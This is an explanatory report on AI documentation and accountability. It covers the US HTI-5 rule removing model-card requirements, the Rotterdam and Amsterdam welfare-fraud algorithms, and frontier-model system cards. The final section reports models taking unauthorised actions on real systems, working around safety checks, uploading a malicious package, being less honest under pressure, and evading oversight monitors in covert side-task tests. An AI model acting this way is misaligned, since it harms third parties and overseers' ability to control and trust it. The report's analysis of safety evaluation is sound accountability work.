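On December 22, 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement, which had been in force for less than a year. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. According to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and three of its instructions on January 1, 2027. The requirement for source attributes ends on December 28, so vendors must still supply them until then.

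In its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that less regulation will give software companies more time to meet their customers' needs. It also expects that lower costs will bring new companies into the market and give hospitals more choice. The argument applies to the whole certification programme, not only its AI provisions.

Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that HTI-5 removes the source attributes, the requirement to manage risks and the duty to keep both up to date. The rule also abolishes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from 34 in the original proposal, and revises seven. After hearing from the public, ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but kept the one that affected model cards.

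The advertised saving of $1.55 billion covers every change in the rule, not just those to model cards. It is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1/0.07 ≈ 1,544). The EHR Association (2026), which represents software vendors, welcomed HTI-5 on the day of its release but did not mention model cards in its statement.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a health blog, one of the agency's final reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, and another was that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The post says the agency also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. The post objects that many tools inside hospital records fall outside the FDA's reviews, which would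 leave the discrimination rules as their only federal safeguard.

### Whether anyone read the cards

In the proposal, ONC said it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It added that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and that no published research showed the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate AI.

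The claim about bedside use is plausible, since a nurse with several sick patients has little reason to read about training data when an alert sounds, and would learn nothing from it about whether this patient has sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. This reply is reasonable, because a purchasing committee may need to read a card only once to affect thousands of patients, but it does not refute ONC's claim, which also covered administrators.

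In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied to the proposal with findings from the state's own inquiry into hospitals. The inquiry began in August 2022 and looked at how hospitals dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial software. Many of the hospitals reported that:

- They relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased.
- They knew little about how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated important information as confidential.

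Some hospitals had also removed race or identifying details from their data but did not report checking how this affected bias. Removing race would not have corrected the algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the bias came from its use of cost.

These findings are good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but weaker evidence that source attributes supplied it. The inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to provide these attributes, and the letter doesn't say how many hospitals answered or when. Bonta adds that healthcare providers told state officials they valued clear information from vendors. This doesn't show that ONC was wrong about use, because people can value information and still not read it.

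The letter is more persuasive about how to respond to low use. If hospitals find the cards hard to understand, the government could revise them. ONC could have required vendors to report how often users opened the cards, or moved the information from the clinical screen to the purchasing process. Less than a year of operation was also a short time to expect published research, because hospitals may buy such software only once every several years.

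Bonta also argues from hospitals' legal duties, which apply regardless of who opened the cards. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose much of this information. HTI-5 removes the vendors' duty but not the hospitals', so hospitals will have to get the information some other way.

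ONC had also argued that it was unfair to regulate vendors of certified software when other companies sold similar AI tools without the same oversight. Bonta replied that certification has influence well beyond the companies in the programme because almost all hospitals rely on it. The inconsistency is real, but removing the rule will leave hospitals with less information about both kinds of product.

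Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may lack the lawyers or statisticians to know what to request. Under the federal rule, both had received the same information without negotiating.

A hospital could learn more from records of how staff respond to a tool than from the vendor's card. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, has been testing software that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, according to Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers therefore overturned 58% of the decisions not to approve (22 of every 38). A hospital could similarly count the sepsis alerts that its doctors rejected, but it would also need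 to look for sepsis cases in which the alert never sounded.

### Accuracy claims and the Pieces settlement

Vendors make claims about accuracy whether or not a rule requires a model card, and a false claim can break consumer law. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI product summarized patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the product patient data.

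Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton's office concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law, and the settlement did not impose a fine. Bonta's letter cites the case as an example of a developer making false claims, but a settlement without an admission doesn't establish that the claims were false.

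The advertised rate would have been very hard to prove. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 100,000, this chance falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the company would therefore have needed experts to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on what the experts counted as severe. They might count an invented allergy but not a wrong date, even if the date later led a doctor to stop a treatment too early.

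Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor to support its claims. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses and explain the product's limitations. These terms overlap with the source attributes, but they bind only one company and came after hospitals had bought the product.

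HTI-5 does not prevent a state from bringing another case like this. But an investigator needs a specific statement to compare with the evidence, and Pieces was open to a case because it had published a number. If a vendor calls its sepsis alert "highly accurate" and gives no recall, threshold or definition of sepsis, the claim is much harder to prove wrong. From December 28, the certification rules will no longer require the vendor to say more.

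## Welfare-fraud algorithms in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam built models to decide which welfare recipients or applicants their officials should check. Rotterdam used one until 2021 to select existing recipients. Amsterdam spent years developing a fairer one for new applicants, tried it on real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. Auditors, journalists and welfare clients read the records of these projects, and some of these readers changed what the cities did.

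### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients, too many to interview regularly. In 2016 the city began developing a model to select people for re-examination, with the consultancy Accenture as a contractor. *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), the city's own account, gives the two main aims as paying out less money to people who are not entitled to it and bothering fewer people who follow the rules.

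A 2017 pilot compared people with high scores with a randomly chosen group. The city ended or reclaimed benefits in about 40% of the high-scoring cases and 30% of the random ones. It ended benefits in 22% of 151 high-scoring cases and 9% of the random ones. The model had some predictive power, but the city found no reason to end or reclaim benefits in most high-scoring cases.

The project team also recorded two problems with the data. The datasets lacked a good description, which datasheets are meant to provide. The first set of data also showed many of a person's characteristics only as they stood after the investigation. A model trained on them would have relied on information that was not available beforehand, much as the first Epic sepsis model relied on doctors' antibiotic orders. The team requested more data to avoid this.

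Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the version that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021 in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. It had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Like the second Epic sepsis model, it combined many decision trees, in this case 500. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data, and the combined result was a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked all recipients by score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023).

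A high score did not directly reduce anyone's benefit, but a re-examination could involve bank statements or a home visit, and small errors could lead to cuts or demands for repayment. The city insists that a re-examination is a periodic conversation and not a fraud inquiry, in a set of answers to the city council (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, 2023), although it had itself named the project "welfare fraud analytics".

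### The audit office's warning

In April 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie*, a report on the city's algorithms. The auditors could not trace which choices the city had made on ethical questions about the welfare model. They also found that people called in for re-examination could not get a clear view of the algorithm's role. They warned that inputs such as low literacy could act as proxies for other traits and so produce biased results. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

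An internal audit requested by a director in the welfare department had raised similar concerns two months earlier, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023). The city completed its last re-examinations based on the model in 2021 and then selected people at random. It later told journalists that it had suspended the model because its own tests had found bias it could not remove.

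Journalists published their findings on the model in March 2023, almost two years after the auditors' report. Some accounts, including *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, still credit the journalists with ending the model's use.

In a letter to the city, the trade union FNV (2021) and a civil-rights group objected that the audit office's guidelines dealt mainly with whether data were correct, and not with whether drawing up automated lists of suspects violated people's rights.

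### How journalists got the files

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with the magazine WIRED on the Rotterdam investigation. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to release its model. The city first supplied the code used to train the model, a list of the inputs and their importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It released the trained model after months of negotiation.

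Rotterdam refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns, and sent charts of each input instead. The file containing the charts also held the rows of data behind them, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had included these rows by mistake. The journalists kept the data for their analysis because they judged that doing so was in the public interest.

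Their access was therefore partly luck, as Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, asked the country's ten largest cities for impact assessments of their algorithms, and eight missed the legal deadline for a decision.

### What raised a person's score

With the model and the data, the journalists could test one trait at a time. To test gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and left the other inputs unchanged. They then ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each scored above the cutoff for the top 10%.

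| Change between the two copies | Increase in people above the cutoff |
| --- | --- |
| From strong to poor Dutch, across all the language inputs | 2.2 times as many |
| From having passed the Dutch language requirement 720 days earlier to not having passed it | More than 1.5 times |
| From man to woman | 1.25 times |
| From single Dutch man to migrant mother | More than 5 times |

Age had the largest effect of any single input. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher.

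The method also separates a trait's effect from the effects of traits that tend to accompany it. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other inputs, such as relationship history. However, the method creates some unlikely profiles, such as a 60-year-old with a small child, which the model may score oddly.

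### What the Rotterdam files could not explain

These tests show that the model treated people differently, but not whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others. The journalists did not have the outcomes of the investigations in the training data, so they could not check whether women with high scores had broken the rules as often as men with the same scores.

The training data gave good reason to doubt the scores. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880, so the model had very few examples of young people to learn from. Some of the investigations that produced the data had targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A model trained on them could learn where the city had looked for violations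 rather than where violations were most common.

The files also did not explain why many inputs were included. The city could not tell the journalists what the language code "0" meant, although people with that code were over-represented among high scorers. It said it had changed its selection of inputs four times before 2021. The 2018 project report lists a "Technical Decisions Document" that the team updated as it worked. The auditors could not trace the ethical choices, so this document probably either omitted them or was not available to the auditors.

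Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook did not mention the script, and the city had not made anyone responsible for running it. The city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### Amsterdam's recorded choices

Amsterdam began designing its system, Smart Check, in 2019. The fullest account is a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers were already screening applications and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening, flag fewer people, find a higher share of applications with errors and avoid bias.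 The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so people can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The city also had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

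| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was less fair to Dutch applicants by the second measure and less fair to non-Dutch applicants by the other three. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The Rotterdam auditors could not find this kind of explanation of what was chosen, what was rejected and why.

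The choice had a cost that follows from the arithmetic:

wrongly flagged share of all applicants = share with nothing to investigate × wrongly flagged share of that group

Dividing the third row of the table by the fourth shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, in the judgement of the city's staff. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure from 17.7% to 13.7% to equalise the groups on its chosen measure, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (13.7/40.3), compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. When the share of applicants with nothing to investigate differs between groups, a model that flags any of those applicants cannot be equal on both measures.

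### The first bias test and the correction

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

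Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants needed investigation. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both groups to about 50. Among applicants who didn't need investigation, the team would count Western cases less and non-Western cases more. This makes the model less likely to flag applicants because of inputs associated with a non-Western nationality.

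On the old applications, the change removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals. It did not correct the bias against men, which the team had not tried to remove. It also made the model less fair to parents, whom the city had not examined as a group. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### Objections from welfare clients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. In response to its criticism, the team reduced the number of inputs and removed age.

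In March 2022, before the first bias test, the council called for the project to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the project. Its Open Research Amsterdam page on citizen participation describes the council's contribution as "valuable input".

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. A model that treats migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and the city would struggle to detect this.

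### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

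Some of the team wanted about another year to improve Smart Check. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot would end. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Smart Check's entry in the national register of government algorithms, titled *Researchworthiness*, does not include these results. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes the pilot as under way. It presents the expected benefits, such as more equal treatment and fewer needless investigations, as advantages of the new approach. It dates the pilot to April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

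### Why the bias changed direction

The training data can explain the increase in flags. More than half of the training cases were labelled as needing investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If a model learns from data in which half the cases are positive, its scores will be too high where positives are rare. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If the true share is 7% and the applicants are otherwise similar, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 corrects them to 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. The city could have compensated by raising the threshold.

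A poor threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports could not establish the cause, but the records narrow it down. The corrected model had looked nearly equal by nationality on the old applications and still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The pilot used the same model, so something else must have differed between the two tests. There are at least three possibilities:

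- **Different applicants.** The team had set the size of the correction using past cases. If the groups differed less among the new applicants, the same correction would have been too strong and shifted the burden to Dutch applicants.
- **Different judgements.** A flag counts as wrong only if staff decide that there was nothing to investigate, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If staff became less suspicious of women's applications, more of the model's flags for women would count as mistakes.
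- **Chance.** Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 points would be within the 95% margin of error of about 3 points. If the figures were 25% and 30.5%, the gap would be too large to attribute easily to chance.

The earlier test could not have ruled these out, because it measured fairness on one set of applications, as judged by one set of staff. Amsterdam had trained Smart Check on 3,400 earlier investigations, so the data reflected whom officials had chosen to investigate. Rotterdam's plan for a successor model would have avoided this source of bias by training only on people the city had selected at random.

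### Who could call each city to account

Several groups tried to act as a forum, in Bovens's sense, with different documents and powers.

| City | Who asked | What they had | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotterdam | Audit office | Access to the city's organisation and records | The city accepted six recommendations and stopped using the model in 2021 |
| Rotterdam | Journalists | Model, code and leaked training data | Public evidence of which traits raised scores; the city paused work on a successor three months later |
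| Rotterdam | People selected for re-examination | No clear account of the algorithm's role | They had little basis for an objection |
| Amsterdam | Participation Council | The city's plans, presented at meetings | Fewer inputs, but no halt |
| Amsterdam | Elected city council | Notice in the month the pilot was due to start, then its results | The responsible official stopped the project and explained why |
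| Amsterdam | Journalists | Several versions of the model, and test results by group | A public account 18 months after the decision |

The audit office had the clearest effect in Rotterdam. Its report also led the city to write new rules for governing algorithms, according to Gemeente Rotterdam (2021). The auditors later did a second review at the council's request and were much less critical (Gemeente.nu, *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*). The journalists' influence is harder to judge. The city paused its successor model in June 2023, soon after their investigation, but the privacy regulator and council members were also asking questions that summer.

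The people whom the model selected had the most at stake and the least information. According to Rotterdam's 2023 assessment, the official conducting a re-examination does not know how the city selected the person. This prevents a high score from influencing the official, but it also means that the official cannot tell the person whether an algorithm was involved. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with journalists, so the city ran their tests itself and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

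The Participation Council no longer exists. The elected council withdrew the ordinance that had established it, acting on a proposal dated December 12, 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). No evidence connects the withdrawal to Smart Check, but any future project will need another way to hear from welfare clients.

### Two readings of Amsterdam's decision

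Documentation arguably worked in Amsterdam. The city had written down measurable aims and a definition of fairness, and had tested its caseworkers for comparison. When the pilot missed those aims, officials could see that it had failed and ended it within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its models for about four years without using a bias test that was in the code.

On the other reading, the documents covered whether Smart Check met the city's definition of fairness, when the real question was whether the city should have been scoring welfare applicants for suspicion at all. The Participation Council had raised that question 20 months before the project ended. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, felt that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to decide. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have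 not applied.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the decision to stop also had victims. The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 investigation.

The first reading is convincing about whether the model worked, because the city would probably not have noticed the reversed bias without its tests. But it does not address the second, because the city carried out its impact assessments and bias tests on a project that officials had already chosen. A short decision record written in 2019 could have listed the alternatives, including better training for caseworkers and de Zwart's search for people missing out on benefits. The elected council could then have voted on the options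 before the city spent half a million euros on the project.

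## System cards for frontier language models

A system card documents a deployed AI product or model family, including its safeguards and safety tests as well as the model itself. The largest AI developers publish one with most major releases, so readers don't have to file a freedom-of-information request, as journalists did in Rotterdam. However, the cards are long. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

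### How a short card became a long report

A card for a smile detector can fit on two pages because the model does one thing. People use a language model to write software, ask about symptoms and draft contracts, so a few error rates can't describe it. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers have since adopted policies that commit them to testing new models for catastrophic risks, and they report many of the results in their system cards.

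Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes some of the longest system cards. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about 150 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200. Fable and Mythos are the same trained model. Fable is for general use and has extra filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser filters.

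OpenAI's cards are shorter than Anthropic's. The longest OpenAI card in Campsie and colleagues' collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Google published only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 and often left out the results, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic's much longer card also withheld some results.

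The main parts of the Mythos 5.1 card are:

| Part | Pages | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, usage policy, outside testers |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws, filters against misuse |
| Safeguards | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
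| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and hidden instructions in what it reads |
| Alignment | 49 | Honesty, cheating in training, behaviour in internal use, reliability of the tests |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and other fields |

The description of the training data is less than a page long. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives no proportions. This is far less detail than a datasheet requires.

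The card is more informative about bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It also found that the model worked around safety checks while trying to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Readers can't work out the number of incidents without knowing how many outputs Anthropic monitored. If it monitored 100 million, there could have been nearly 10,000 incidents.

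Some design choices come with reasons. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters block more harmless requests than those of Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model that is better at cyberattacks. This explains why the filters are stricter, but not how many programmers Anthropic would be willing to block to stop one attacker.

### How "very low" became "low"

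Anthropic also rates the chance that misaligned AI will contribute to a catastrophe. A model with access to sensitive systems might act against its makers' intentions, conceal this, and cause lasting damage. The rating appears both in system cards, which each accompany one release, and in risk reports, which cover all of the company's models at a given date and explain the full argument. Risk reports can therefore include models that the public never gets. The August 2026 report covers "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

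The rating changed as follows in 2026:

| Date | Document or event | Risk from misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Risk report | Very low |
| June | Card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the detailed section |
| June 25 | Correction to that card | Very low |
| July 24 | Card for Opus 5 | Very low, citing the rating for Fable 5 |
| July 30 and August 4 | Disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests | |
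| August 14 | Risk report | Low |
| September 1 | Card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic (2026) disclosed the June mistake by listing the correction in the card's changelog. Seven weeks later, the company adopted the same word as its actual rating.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents. In three, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity filters for all these tests.

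Anthropic investigated and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described milder versions of this behaviour in earlier system cards. It was most concerned about a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public library of Python software.

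#### The argument behind the rating

In the August report, Anthropic divides misalignment into three types and estimates the risk from each, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In outline:

risk = sum over types of (probability × harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

| Type of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
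| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Many of the claims in the table depend on a further claim, that the models are not good at acting covertly.

Anthropic thought that the argument probably still justified a rating below "low", but it chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Doubt about an argument can raise a risk estimate even if the argument has not changed. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of serious, unnoticed misalignment is 1 in 1,000 if the argument's assumptions hold and 1 in 10 if they don't. With a 1% chance that the assumptions are wrong, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. With a 10% chance, it is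 about 1.1%. Anthropic's card does not attach a probability to "low" or "very low", so an outsider can't tell how far the estimate moved.

Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but finds parts of the argument weak. The formula is true by definition, and nobody knows how to measure most of its terms. Anthropic also relies on monitoring to catch misbehaviour, yet its test environment had unintended internet access in 141,006 cases. The company noticed the three intrusions only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. This objection is strong because the argument depends on the kind of monitoring that failed. Anthropic can fairly reply that a test environment run by another company differs from its own internal systems.

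The February and August ratings are also hard to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February calls this threat "sabotage", while the August report calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Part of the change in rating could come from a broader definition, although Anthropic attributes it to the incidents.

#### What the September card added

The Mythos 5.1 card lists the claims that the new model affects without repeating the argument, so a reader needs both documents to check the rating. The most important update concerns covert action. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a second model detecting it. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, the April model that held the previous record.

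Anthropic had meanwhile introduced a stronger monitor. Mythos 5.1 evaded it in 22% of attempts with step-by-step reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had evaded the older monitor in 15% of attempts in both settings. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not much better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at undermining the oversight in place when it was released. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the monitor improving as fast as the models.

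Anthropic also acknowledges that its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model for less time. System cards written at release will often have this weakness, since that is when a company has the least experience with the model.

A single rating can also distract readers from the rest of a 186-page report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that most news coverage of the August report led with the change to "low". It argues that the missing filters, which Anthropic disclosed in a later section, were more serious.

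### What METR reviewed

The Mythos 5.1 card includes findings from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic describes these findings as consistent with its own assessment, but METR was examining the risk that AI could automate or greatly speed up AI research, rather than the risk from misalignment. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. These reviews therefore don't confirm that the risk from misalignment is low.

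METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran three kinds of test, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model was especially good at tasks with clear, frequent feedback, but below expert level at those requiring a researcher's judgement.

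The work was independent in some ways. Anthropic did not pay for it, and METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. But Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and it controlled METR's access. METR also discloses that Anthropic and other AI companies have given it free use of their models for research. The same text appears in the card and on METR's website, so the two count as one source.

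METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample size, the questions and their framing made the results weak evidence.

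The August risk report, which introduced the new misalignment rating, received less scrutiny of this sort. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of a risk report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for this one. Anthropic did arrange for METR to investigate the cybersecurity incidents under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks. That investigation would be more directly relevant to the rating than METR's tests of research ability.

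Greater access can make a review more informed but harder for the public to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared far more internal information, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that evidence had been redacted and describe which findings depended on it. Readers have to trust METR's account of the evidence they cannot see.

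Investigators also have to match names across documents. METR (2026) explains in its summary for Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, that the October assessment calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Without that note, an investigator might treat the two documents as evidence about different models. The summary gives METR's view as of September 23, almost seven weeks before publication.

### Why the scores are uncertain

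Some differences between models in a system card are too small to mean much. In one test, Mythos 5.1 found a software flaw in 78.7% of trials, Opus 5 in 79.4% and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. If each of the test's roughly 830 starting points had one independent trial, the 95% margin of error on each score would be about 2.7 percentage points. But the starting points come from only 228 software projects, and starting points from the same project may be easy or hard for the same reason, so the true margin is probably larger. Anthropic sensibly treats the three models as roughly equal.

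The company also combines many benchmarks into one index of ability:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

Each model's score lies inside the intervals of the other two. Anthropic calculated the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time without a random fifth of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on which of these benchmarks are included, but probably understate how much it would change with a new set. If the index were a simple average, this method would produce an interval about half as wide as the usual confidence interval. However, models tested on the same benchmarks can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because an unusually hard benchmark lowers all their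 scores.

#### Changes to the test

Confidence intervals of this kind don't cover changes in how a company runs a test. For the September card, Anthropic updated its version of a virology test to suit newer models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, which reversed their ranking although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful and reports both sets of scores, so readers can see that the ranking deserves little weight.

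Developers also drop tests that have become too easy. Recent Claude models beat the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Skipping them was a sensible use of time, but the rating for automated research now depends more on staff impressions. This is partly why Anthropic was less confident in that rating in the August report.

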